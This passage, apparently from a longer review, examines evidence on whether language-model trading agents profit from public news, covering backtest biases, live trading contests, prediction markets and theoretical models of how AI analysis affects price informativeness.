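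The strategy's profit also shrank over time. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above cash divided by its volatility, and for a broad share index it is typically about 0.5 over long periods. Before costs, the strategy's annualised ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' growing use of language models contributed to the decline. Such use can't explain much of the first drop, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in November 2022. The figures for the first and last periods are very imprecise, since a ratio measured over a single quarter has a standard error of about 2.

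The study's ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-1 and GPT-2 failed, while GPT-3.5 reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.66 and GPT-4 reached 2.97. All four models are long obsolete, and the ability to tell good news from bad is no longer rare.

Newer evidence is less encouraging for agents that trade large companies. Wang used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, to score the tone of headlines about 56 large US companies. The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.021 with the next day's returns, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have eliminated the profit. Wang also measured the profit still available an hour after earnings and guidance headlines about ten of these companies in 2026. Trades made then earned an average of 0.41% after costs, but with only 143 events the uncertainty range runs from about −0.3% to +1.1%, which includes both no profit and a very good one.

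### Look-ahead bias

Many papers on trading agents report far better results, nearly always from *backtests*, in which the agent trades in a replay of past markets. The most serious fault in these tests is look-ahead bias, where the agent has information that nobody had at the time.

Careless dating is one source of false profits in backtests. Suppose a company raises its forecast at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. A test that matches news to prices by calendar date lets the agent buy at that day's 4:00 price, before the news existed. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings or guidance headlines and sells short after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 when headlines were released at their true publication times and trades were made at the next opening price.

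A harder problem is that the model may remember what happened to the price. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) mentions Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% in a day in July 2020 after news of a US government loan to make drug ingredients. A model trained later may well have read about it. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's name and a 20-day period in 2022, it guessed the direction of the share price correctly 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

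It is unclear how much memory inflates profits. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the test period with models also trained on later text. The later text raised one model's average portfolio return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points, a fairly modest gain. *Profit Mirage* found much larger effects in complete trading agents. According to Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, even the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended. But the market also changes between periods, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Wang's agents recalled 2022 well, yet GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when it was given the companies' real names.

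### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by testing a model only on dates after its training ended, but that leaves very little data for a new model. They can also disguise older data, as in the KTD-FIN benchmark from *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Agents in this benchmark trade the stocks of 300 large Chinese companies that have been given false names, and they see day numbers instead of dates. To check the disguise, the authors asked ten models to identify the company and date in 200 examples. No model got both the company (in five guesses) and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

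Hiding the shares' names changed how agents reasoned. When one model saw a share's real name, it called the share a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more, although the only other information it had was numbers derived from past prices and trading volumes. It declined to trade in all 25 trials when given the same numbers without the name.

Ten leading models then traded the disguised market from January 2024 to April 2026. Zhu and colleagues separated each return into what the agent earned by holding the market, what it earned by favouring styles of share that did well, and *alpha*, the remainder. Alpha was close to zero for one model and negative for the other nine. These agents saw no news, so the result shows only how well they picked shares from price data.

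Wang's benchmark does include news, with company names hidden in half of the main tests. Across 91 runs of six models in 2020, 2022 and 2026, none had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Two of the models had no measurable change in returns when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with headlines about the wrong company. That is fairly strong evidence that these agents gained little from reading the news. However, they decided only once every five trading days, traded only very large companies, and did not use the strongest models available. An agent that reacted within minutes to news about small companies might do better.

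### Costs, short samples and many attempts

A backtest can also mislead even when it uses no information from the future. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies in November 2026 and found that none fully reported its trading costs or how it chose its final set-up. Of ten studies that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight tested for less than a year at a stretch. Only four showed results for two or more distinct market periods. The reviewers picked the studies by hand, so these counts may not represent the whole field. In the much larger survey by Xia and colleagues, 50 of 80 studies reported splitting their data chronologically.

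A year of trading is too short to show much about an agent's skill. In Wang's tests, an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year for the result of a single run to be statistically significant. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart.

Repeated attempts make short tests much more misleading. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a researcher tries 20 independent, worthless versions of a prompt and reports the best, its ratio will be about 1.9 on average, which looks excellent. Xu and colleagues found a mild form of this in FinMem, a well-known agent whose designers chose its risk setting based on which one earned the most during the test itself.

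The choice of companies can have the same effect. Wang's 56 companies are large today partly because their shares did well. Holding equal amounts of all of them in 2020 would have returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but nobody had that list in January 2020. Testing a strategy on companies chosen this way introduces *survivorship bias*. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), much of the alpha vanished once the study controlled for survivorship and look-ahead bias.

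In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Ye, Han and colleagues argue that reported alpha from such agents should not count as evidence that they are ready to trade with real money. They reproduced TradingAgents, a system in which several model-driven "analysts" confer, and tested it on five stocks over one year. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. With so little data, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

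Ye, Han and colleagues also describe problems that a perfect backtest would not fix. In a passage reprinted in harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, they argue that a model's confident wording is not a probability anyone can safely trade on, and that a model's skill at explaining a trade doesn't mean it can execute the trade well. They would use the language model only to extract information from news and filings, and leave forecasts, position sizes and orders to separate programs. Researchers could then check whether the model had read a filing correctly, instead of waiting years for enough trading results.

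## Do agents make money from public news in live markets?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that a language-model agent can make money from public news in a live market. The most promising result comes from a simulated portfolio, and agents in live contests have mostly lost money or done no better than an index fund. Luck could often explain the results of these tests, although look-ahead bias could not, because the tests ran forward in time.

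### A score for every large US company

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, ran the broadest of these tests. From April 2025, they asked a leading US model every night about each company in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies. The model searched the web, decided what to read, and scored each share from −5 to +5 for periods from one day to one year. By January 2026, they had nearly 156,000 sets of scores.

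They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the 20 shares with the highest one-day scores when the market opened, updating the list every morning and putting more money into larger companies. This portfolio gained about 50% in nine months, while the index gained about 26%. Its alpha, the return left after adjusting for six common sources of return such as the movement of the whole market, was 18.4 basis points a day, or roughly 46% a year.

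Trading costs would not have removed that profit for a small investor. About 57% of the 20 holdings changed each day, but the gap between buying and selling prices averaged only 1.6 basis points. The portfolio was hypothetical, though, and the calculation leaves out how its trades would have moved prices.

The model seemed unable to pick losers, since the 20 shares with the lowest scores did not do significantly worse than expected. Chen and Pu suggest that good news tends to be clear, whereas companies surround bad news with optimistic language and small investors urge each other to buy after a fall. But the test may have been too noisy to detect underperformance. Over one day, the estimated alphas of the lowest-ranked portfolios were mostly between −10 and −20 basis points, about as large as the gain of the top-ranked shares. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the opposite pattern in headlines,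 with most of the drift coming after bad news.

### How much of the gain was skill?

The alpha has a *t-statistic* (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.46. This implies a standard error of about 7.5 basis points and a 95% range of about 4 to 33 basis points a day. If the model had no skill, a single test would produce a result this far from zero about 1.4% of the time. But finance researchers try many strategies and mostly publish the ones that work. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that a newly discovered pattern should therefore need a t-statistic of about 3.

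The result doesn't seem to come from the choice of 20 shares. The top 10 had an alpha of 18.8 basis points a day, the top 50 had 15.8, and the top 100 had 11.8, with t-statistics between 2.0 and 2.3.

The draft's numbers are inconsistent, though. Its regression tables give the top 20 an alpha of 33.4 basis points with a t-statistic of 2.96, far above the figures in the text. The average return in those tables would compound to about 75% over their 158 trading days. The lower alpha in the text fits the reported 50% gain much better.

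The risk adjustment is a bigger problem. The difference between the portfolio's return and the index's is only about 9 basis points a day, half of the reported alpha. Most of the other half comes from an estimate that the portfolio rose only about 0.3% when the market rose 1%. That is very strange for a portfolio that held Broadcom on 63% of days, Nvidia on 61% and Microsoft on 54%, because shares like these usually move at least as much as the market.

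A mismatch in timing might explain it. Chen and Pu measured the portfolio's returns from one morning's open to the next, but standard published market returns run from close to close. If they used those figures, each pair of returns covered partly different hours, which would make the portfolio look less tied to the market than it was. In a rising market, this error would make ordinary market gains look like alpha. If the portfolio had a normal sensitivity to the market, its alpha would be perhaps 10 basis points a day, which might not be statistically significant.

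The gain also may not have come from reacting to news. If the model had been identifying news that prices hadn't fully absorbed, its advantage should have faded within days. But portfolios based on its one-week and one-month scores had alphas of about 17 basis points a day, nearly the same as for the one-day scores. Over a month, that adds up to about 3.6%, an implausibly long and large underreaction for some of the most closely watched companies in the world. A simpler explanation is that the model gave high scores to large, fast-growing technology companies during nine months in which they did very well.

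A longer record would help distinguish between these explanations. Chen and Pu planned to keep updating their results, but the preliminary draft of January 2026 seems to be the latest version of the paper. Repeating the test on the same dates with a newer model would introduce look-ahead bias.

### Contests between models

Several groups have given language models identical starting conditions and let them trade at live prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models prices and news summaries for 15 US shares and, separately, for ten Polymarket contracts. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made six models search for their own news and trade US shares, Chinese shares and crypto. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a trial in which ten models traded mostly currencies. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gave six models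 real money to trade crypto. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists their final balances.

| Contest | Length | Starting money per model | Benchmark return | Models' returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 50 trading days from August 2025 | Simulated | None in results | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Same 50 days | Simulated | None in results | −57.6% to +20.5%; 17 of 21 lost money |
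| AI-Trader, US shares | 1 October to 7 November 2025 | Not stated | +1.9% (Nasdaq-100 fund) | −0.1% to +9.6%; 3 of 6 beat the fund |
| AI-Trader, Chinese shares | Same dates | Not stated | +1.7% (SSE 50 index) | −3.9% to +1.3%; none beat the index |
| AI-Trader, crypto | 1 to 14 November 2025 | Not stated | −14.3% (crypto index) | −18.6% to −12.2%; 1 of 6 beat the index |
| HKU, mostly currencies | Six weeks from April 2026 | $100,000 | None in results | −15.1% to +9.9% |
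| Alpha Arena, crypto | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | $10,000 | None in ForkLog's list | −58.7% to +22.3%; 4 of 6 lost money |

Only four of AI-Trader's 18 results beat the relevant index. All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on US shares, but the S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same dates. Only two models clearly beat that. LiveTradeBench did not include trading costs, which would have lowered every model's return.

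AI-Trader includes examples of news both helping and hurting agents. On 10 October 2025, a DeepSeek agent found a post by President Trump threatening large tariffs on China and cut its technology holdings from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%. Fan and colleagues credit this cut with sparing the agent much of that day's fall. Later that month, the same model read a single article describing China's market as a "structural slow bull", bought coal and bank shares without checking further, and then missed a rally.

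Alpha Arena's first season can't show whether agents profit from news, because the models saw no news. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, they traded on numerical data alone. Ross's *Zero alpha* reports that they could choose among six crypto assets and made a decision every three minutes. Together the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worst, losing 59% according to ForkLog and 63% according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

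Grok 4.2 won a two-week follow-up season with a 12% gain. ForkLog reported that trading continued afterwards and that by 8 December 2025 Grok 4.2 was the only model still in profit.

### What a six-week contest can show

A short contest can reveal bad risk control, but it can't identify a good trader unless the trader is extraordinarily good. Suppose an agent has no skill, and its return differs from the index's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15% a year. Over six weeks, or 30 trading days, the standard deviation is

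$$15\% \times \sqrt{\frac{30}{252}} \approx 5.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If such agents traded independently, the best of six would on average finish about 6.6 points ahead of the index, and the best of ten about 8 points ahead. MiniMax-M2, the winner of AI-Trader's US contest, beat its index by 7.7 points, which is about what luck would produce.

For an agent with a true alpha of $\alpha$ a year, and random differences from the index of $\sigma$ a year, the number of years needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 is

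$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma$ at 15%, an alpha of 5% a year, which would be excellent for a professional investor, would take 36 years to detect. The 46% alpha that Chen and Pu report would take about five months. The contests are therefore evidence against enormous, reliable profits, but they provide almost no evidence for or against modest ones.

The rankings also change from one contest to another. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena in the second half of October 2025. In AI-Trader, over a period that included those weeks, it came fifth of six in US shares and last in Chinese shares. DeepSeek models came second in both Alpha Arena and AI-Trader's US contest, then last in the Hong Kong trial. The model versions and rules differed, but the results would probably be more consistent if some models were much better at trading in general. In LiveTradeBench, models'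 performance in US shares had almost no correlation with their performance on Polymarket.

An agent that leads partway through a trading contest may finish with little profit. At one point in Alpha Arena, DeepSeek had made more than $13,000 on its original $10,000, according to ForkLog. It finished with a profit of $489.

Qwen gained 9.9% in the Hong Kong currency trial. Currencies have no obvious equivalent of an index that rises over time, so the sensible comparison is with holding cash, and by that standard the gain looks good. But the agents could use leverage, so luck alone could produce a gain of that size. The university's announcement names Qwen as the most profitable model in one place and Kimi in another. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, lists Qwen first.

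Behaviour is easier to measure than skill, because each agent makes many decisions. In the Hong Kong trial, three models made more than 1,000 trades each in six weeks, while Grok made about 200. Trading more did not bring higher returns. DeepSeek and Gemini used relatively high leverage and had larger falls in value, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and ended close to where it started.

Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, which runs trading contests for AI models, said in ThinkAdvisor (2026) that giving a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet". Nof1 makes software that customers use to build agents around their own strategies, so it has a commercial reason to argue that a model alone isn't enough. In the next season of its contest, it plans to let models search the web and think for longer.

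### A winning account that ran without its AI

A trading system can beat the market even if its language model contributes nothing. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one Claude model reads company news and another reads economic news. Ordinary code then combines their reports with recent price trends to choose about ten stocks. From 11 March to 28 August 2026, the system's $100,000 paper account gained 34.5%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%.

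But the account ran throughout on fallback rules, which are fixed calculations that replace the models' reports when the reports are missing or unusable. The profit therefore came from a program that bought shares whose prices had recently risen. The account was also much riskier than the index fund. At its worst, it was 26.8% below its previous peak, while the fund never fell more than 6.3%. The account's Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's.

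Jia and colleagues later replayed the period with and without the models. All three versions gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. When the economic-news model could decide how much cash to hold, its recommendation on nearly every date amounted to keeping 5% in cash. A rule that always kept 5% in cash did about as well.

The replays also show that a simulation can overstate returns. Over the dates both covered, the original replay's return was 25.8 percentage points higher than the paper account's, partly because some of the account's orders were not filled and it still held remnants of old positions.

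### The cost of thinking

A language-model agent may understand news better if it reasons for longer, but the price can move in the meantime. Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, using a simulated market that kept moving while the agent reasoned. They varied how much the models reasoned and how fast the market moved.

The agents had to decide which *tenders* to accept. A tender is a short-lived offer to trade a large block of shares at a set price. For example, a client might offer to sell 10,000 shares at $19.90 when the market price is $20. The agent would make $1,000 if it could resell them all at $20, but it would lose $500 if selling so many shares quickly brought an average of only $19.85. It has to judge how many shares the market can absorb, and then sell them before the price moves.

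Extra reasoning helped agents choose between tenders and improved trades whose timing depended on market conditions. But agents that reasoned for longer sometimes tried to accept expired tenders. They also ended up holding shares they had meant to sell. How much these delays mattered depended on the speed of the market.

Agents did better when Cheng and colleagues moved part of the work into ordinary code. The agents still judged the tenders, but software did some of the calculations in advance and sold the shares afterwards. This division makes sense because choosing a tender is one fairly difficult decision, while selling the shares takes many simple, quick decisions.

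With this help, the agents improved enough to be competitive with an algorithm that used no language model, but that gives a trader little reason to add one. A trader may have more reason to use a language model when the decision depends on a long news article, because a fixed formula is much worse at reading an article than at pricing a block of shares.

### Prediction markets

Most agents in LiveTradeBench lost money on Polymarket, a prediction market, even though they cited news in 98% of their explanations for trades there, compared with 83% for US shares. Prediction markets might seem better suited to a language model than stock markets, because an agent that reads the news well could buy whenever its estimate of an event's probability is higher than the price implies.

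In one market, agents bet on whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire in 2025. On 13 October, most agents switched from betting against a ceasefire to betting on one after two hopeful headlines. The price barely moved and they gained nothing. Four days later, when President Zelenskyy visited the White House, most agents increased their bets, and the price rose the next day. Yu and colleagues treat the first trade as an overreaction and the second as better reasoning. But the agents made the same bet on similar news both times, and two examples can't show that they knew which headline mattered.

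Yu and colleagues also tested whether up-to-date decisions improved returns. They recalculated each agent's return as if it had always held the portfolio it chose several days earlier. On Polymarket, an eight-day delay reduced the average return by about two percentage points. In US shares, a 16-day delay reduced it by only 0.2 points. Fresh news therefore seems to have had some value on Polymarket, though not nearly enough to make most agents profitable. In US shares, the agents' returns came almost entirely from owning the shares rather than from reacting to recent news.

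Some traders make money from mispriced contracts without needing to read news. If exactly one of three candidates must win an election, and contracts on them cost 30, 32 and 35 cents, buying all three costs 97 cents and pays $1. Saguillo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that traders had made about $40 million from inconsistencies of this general kind on Polymarket. A fixed-rule algorithm can add up the prices far faster than a language model can.

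Lists of the most profitable accounts, like the one in the CNA commentary, are weak evidence about bots in general, because thousands of other bots may have lost money. A useful study would follow every automated account from its first trade, including those that failed.

### Which delays can an agent exploit?

An agent can profit from public news only if the price stays wrong for longer than the agent takes to decide. The table shows how much of the mispricing remains after each of three decision times. The longest is about how long the TradingAgents system takes.

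| Time for half the gap to close | Left after 10 seconds | Left after 1 minute | Left after 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 minute | 89% | 50% | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that starts reasoning when the news arrives is too slow to profit from price gaps that close within a second. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well AI systems explain price moves from company news. According to a summary by LeCompte, who reviews investment research, one way to improve a model's answers is to have it judge earnings against what investors expected. But even a model that predicted every price move correctly would earn nothing if its orders arrived after the prices had moved.

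An agent might capture some gaps that last seconds or minutes by deciding in advance how to respond to news. Before a company reports, the model could write a rule such as "buy if profit is above $1.10 and the company raises its outlook", and ordinary code could apply it as soon as the report came out. Cheng and colleagues got their best results from a similar arrangement. The agent would still have to compete with professional firms that have faster connections and their own models. Crypto shows little sign of easy profits at this speed. DXRG's agents lost money there, and the group retracted a result about lagging prices.

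Gaps that last from about ten minutes to a day are the most plausible target, because the model has time to read a long document and loses little of the profit by taking a minute to process it. The drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found between the market's open and close falls in this range, as does Chen and Pu's one-day portfolio. But the drift shrank over the years, and Chen and Pu's result may be due in large part to which shares the model happened to favor.

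When an agent holds a trade for several days or weeks, speed hardly matters, but unrelated price movements are much larger than the gain from the news. These movements typically come to about 6% over ten trading days, so an agent with an expected gain of 1% per trade would need hundreds of trades before its owner could tell skill from luck.

None of these forward tests covered the small companies where drift has been largest. Chen and Pu scored the 1,000 or so largest US companies, and the two contests that included shares were limited to even larger companies. A better test would let agents trade small companies' shares within an hour of the news, with real orders, for at least a year. Even if the agents succeeded, low liquidity would keep the profit on each trade small.

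## What do prices reveal when many agents read the same public record?

An agent that trades on public news pushes the price toward the level the news justifies, so other investors can learn something from the price without reading the news. As more agents read the same documents, each should profit less from doing so. Prices may come to reflect more analysis of public documents but fewer facts that investors discover on their own.

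### Why some profit has to remain

If prices were perfectly accurate, nobody would have a reason to pay for the research that makes them so. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, resolve this paradox with a model in which prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. Some traders pay a cost $c$ to learn something about an asset's return, while the rest see only the price. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so when the price rises, uninformed traders can't tell whether others have good news or whether less of the asset is for sale. Traders keep paying for information until it is worth no more than it costs. At that point,

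$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n},$$

where $\rho^2$ is the share of the purchasable information that the price reveals, $a$ is how strongly traders dislike risk, and $n$ compares the part of the return that traders can learn about with the part that nobody can predict. If $n$ is 1 and $ac$ is 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the information. If the cost halves, it reveals about 95%.

Random supply does not appear in the formula. When supply is more random, the price is harder to interpret, but this makes information more valuable, and enough extra traders buy information to make the price as informative as before.

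AI agents reduce the cost of reading filings and news, so in this model they should make prices more informative and leave each reader less profit. However, the model includes only one kind of information.

### How better analysis can hide new facts

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, November 2026) distinguishes facts that an investor discovers privately, such as unexpectedly strong orders at a supplier, from conclusions that anyone with a good enough model could draw from public records. In the paper's setup, every investor sees the same public record and also receives a private clue about an asset's next payout. Better AI gives investors no extra data, but it lets them extract more from the public record.

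A private clue matters less to an investor who already has a good forecast. In one of Shimao's calculations, the clue has a typical error of 0.7, on a scale where the true value typically varies by 1. The best forecast gives the clue a weight of 0.67 with no useful public data, 0.52 with two useful public observations, and 0.24 with twelve.

The investor's trades then respond less to the clue. The response is

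$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i v_i}.$$

The left side is how much investor $i$'s holding, $h_i$, changes for a small change in the private clue, $s_i$, with the price held fixed. On the right, $\beta_i$ is how much the clue changes the expected payout, $\gamma_i$ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and $v_i$ is the payout variance that the forecast leaves unexplained.

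Better analysis lowers both $\beta_i$ and $v_i$. The lower $\beta_i$ weakens the response, but the lower $v_i$ strengthens it, because an investor with a more certain forecast takes larger positions. In Shimao's main example, with $\gamma_i$ at 0.9, $\beta_i$ falls from 0.197 to 0.125 and $v_i$ from 0.411 to 0.328, so the response falls from 0.53 to 0.42. Shimao proves that the response always falls when investors first deploy the better AI, if the clues concern the same thing that drives the payout and some assumptions about forecasting hold.

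Random buying and selling continues as before, so it now hides more of what investors have privately discovered. But the price also reflects more of the AI's analysis, which helps anyone who couldn't do that analysis themselves.

### How large are these effects?

Shimao measured them in a theoretical market, where every investor makes the best forecast its AI allows, and in simulated markets where neural networks learned from limited data.

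| Effect of wider AI adoption | Theoretical market | Trained neural markets |
|---|---|---|
| What the price adds for an observer with limited tools | +36% | +12.4% |
| What the price adds for an observer with advanced tools | −13% | −6.8% |
| Benefit to one investor of upgrading | −56% | −44% |

The first two rows report information for the theoretical market and forecast accuracy for the neural markets, so only the directions are comparable.

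In the theoretical market, the precision of new information in the price fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when 55% of the investors adopted better AI, then to 2.07 after everyone retrained on the new prices. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the total drop increases the typical error of an estimate based on this part of the price by about 9%, a modest loss. Most of the second drop came from investors who had not upgraded, probably because they could now learn more from the price and relied less on their own clues.

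Shimao tried 180 variations of the theoretical market, and 147 passed the stability checks. All three effects in the table's first column appeared in each of those 147. The variations were similar economies with different settings, so they don't test the model's basic assumptions. The neural results come from only three training runs. In a separate test of newly deployed models, precision fell by about 2% for one type of model and 1% for another, but it rose in one of the three runs for each type.

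The model also holds the quality of private clues fixed, whereas Grossman and Stiglitz's traders choose whether to pay for information. If AI makes visiting suppliers less rewarding, fewer investors will do so, and prices could lose more new information than Shimao estimates. Older trading algorithms may already have had this effect. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Brian Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering.

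Shimao's tests on real data are much less direct. One compared how well a simple statistical model and a richer one predicted earnings surprises, using 58,807 quarterly observations of US companies from 2018 to 2025. Adding the latest share price, market value and monthly return reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%. This fits the idea that prices help weaker analysts more. But the richer model already had a longer price history, so the latest price was bound to add less. The test also did not track changes in investors' use of AI.

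In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol received the same fictional private research estimate along with real company accounts and past share returns. The newer model's forecast moved about 6% less in response to the estimate. Both models responded more strongly to the estimate when they had past returns than when they had only the accounts, although more public data should make a private estimate matter less. In a separate check, the returns did not improve earnings forecasts, so the newer model may not have been getting more information from them.

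### Can agents read each other's trades?

A private fact reaches other investors through the price only if they can work out why the price moved. Galanis tested whether language models can do this. Three agents took turns trading a contract that paid £1 if a fictional company's profit passed a target. Whether it did depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed a certain level. No agent knew all three facts, but together they knew enough to determine whether the contract would pay.

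In the simplest version, each agent knows one fact, and the contract pays if at least two of the facts are "yes". Agent A has a "yes", and the chance of at least one more is 75%, so it should trade until the price is 75 pence. Agent B also has a "yes". It can infer A's fact from the price, because A would have moved the price to 25 pence if its fact were "no". B should therefore buy until the price is close to £1.

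In the hardest version, each agent knows the two facts that match the other agents' letters, and the contract pays only if exactly two are "yes". All three are "yes", so the contract is worthless, but each agent sees two "yes" facts and thinks the chance of a payout is 50%. A and B should both leave the price at 50 pence. Agent C can then find the answer by asking what B would have done if fact C were a "no":

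- B would have seen that fact A was a "yes" and fact C was a "no".
- A's price of 50 pence would have told B that fact B was a "yes", because if A had seen two "no" facts, it would have pushed the price to zero.
- B would have known that exactly two facts were "yes" and raised the price to £1.

B did not do so, which means fact C must be a "yes" and C should sell.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 of these markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final price was within 10 pence of the correct value in 80.6% of markets at the easiest level, and in 100%, 51.4% and 16.7% at the next three levels, in order of difficulty. The second level had the best result because agent C, who traded last, had a fact that was enough on its own to determine the answer.

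At the hardest level, the April models did no better than the weaker models that Galanis tested in January, which succeeded in 18.7% of markets. But the April models were confidently wrong less often (10% of markets against 30%) and left the price near 50 pence more often (66% against 38%). More rounds of trading and public comments did not clearly help. Each level always had the same answer, so some markets may have reached it through careless trading rather than inference. Newer models may do better, since the task is essentially a logic puzzle.

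People also struggle to extract private information from prices. Galanis cites a 2021 analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices contained almost all the public information but less than half the private information. Shimao's theoretical market assumes that investors interpret prices as well as their tools allow. If real agents interpret prices badly, even more private information could go unused.

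### Real markets after ChatGPT's release

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns people using AI tools, because few language-model agents placed their own orders before 2026. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study by Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh, who scored companies by how much AI could help a non-expert understand their filings. After ChatGPT's release, informed trading (trading by people who know or understand more than others) fell at companies with high scores. Trading costs fell too, as expected, because market makers charge everyone more to cover their losses to better-informed traders. The article gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so they may be small.

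In before-and-after comparisons like this, the effects of other events can look like effects of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of a steep fall in share prices and in the middle of a rapid rise in interest rates. Comparing companies with high and low scores removes anything that affected both groups equally. But companies with long, complicated filings may have reacted to the turmoil and recovered from it differently.

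ChatGPT's outages provide a cleaner test because they begin and end suddenly. In one study, share trading fell during outages, especially in companies with very recent news (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Trading with ChatGPT*, 2025). Trades also moved prices less, which suggests that fewer informed traders were active. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares each outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, which removes daily patterns in trading. But outages that last a few hours can't show what happens as investors adopt AI over several years.

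The two results seem to conflict, since informed trading fell both when ChatGPT became available and when it stopped working. One possible explanation is that AI first gives its users an advantage, which shrinks as others adopt it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient but initially widened the gap between better- and worse-informed investors. Funds that adopted it earned 2–4% a year more than other hedge funds, after adjusting for risk. That advantage came partly from their AI specialists, so someone who connects an agent to a brokerage account may not get it.

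### How long can the profits last?

Competition could remove a profit quickly. In the earlier example, where $5 million of a small company's shares traded each day, a single agent earned at most $237 from a 1% price gap. The table shows the results if several identical agents trade at the same moment and each chooses its best order size given what the others do.

| Competing agents | Profit for each | Combined profit |
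|---|---|---|
| 1 | $237 | $237 |
| 2 | $102 | $205 |
| 5 | $24 | $120 |
| 10 | $7 | $69 |
| 20 | $2 | $37 |

If finding each such trade costs an agent $5 in model use, 11 agents can cover their costs, but 12 would all lose money. If the cost falls to 50 cents, 39 agents can cover their costs, but their combined profit before subtracting model costs is about $20, down from $64 with 11 agents. Cheaper analysis leaves less profit for everyone who does it, which is Grossman and Stiglitz's argument on a small scale.

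A better model helps its owner much more if competitors don't have it. In Galanis's January markets, where three agents each started with £1,000, an agent's profit rose with its own score on an index of AI capability and fell as the group's average score rose. The estimates imply that a ten-point improvement would raise an agent's profit by about £104 if only that agent improved, but by about £31 if all three did.

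The best record of profits shrinking over time still comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang's test of a strategy that trades on news headlines, although they call the link between the decline and AI adoption only suggestive. Whatever the cause, the owner of an agent that trades on headlines should not expect results from two years ago to continue.

Some of the profit may be gone before an agent starts. Shimao split companies' earnings surprises into a part that the richer statistical model had predicted from older public data and a part that it had not. On announcement, each unit of unpredicted surprise moved the share price by about 0.43%, compared with about 0.12% for the part that the richer model had predicted but the simple one had not. There was also no detectable drift in the weeks before the announcement. Investors may already have priced in the predictable part, or they may have thought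 it mattered little to the company's value. Either way, an agent that predicted those earnings correctly would have had little left to gain.

Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory predicts that some price drift will survive widespread use of AI, because AI does not remove trading costs or risk. For an ordinary investor's agent, a price gap could therefore last for years without ever being worth trading.

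## Could agents that react alike destabilise a market?

Trading agents that react alike could destabilise a market, and much simpler software has already helped to do so. But in late 2026, the agents that trade without a person's approval probably control too little money to threaten a large market. Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether language-model agents would make a fall in prices worse than the people they replace would.

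### How a small fall grows

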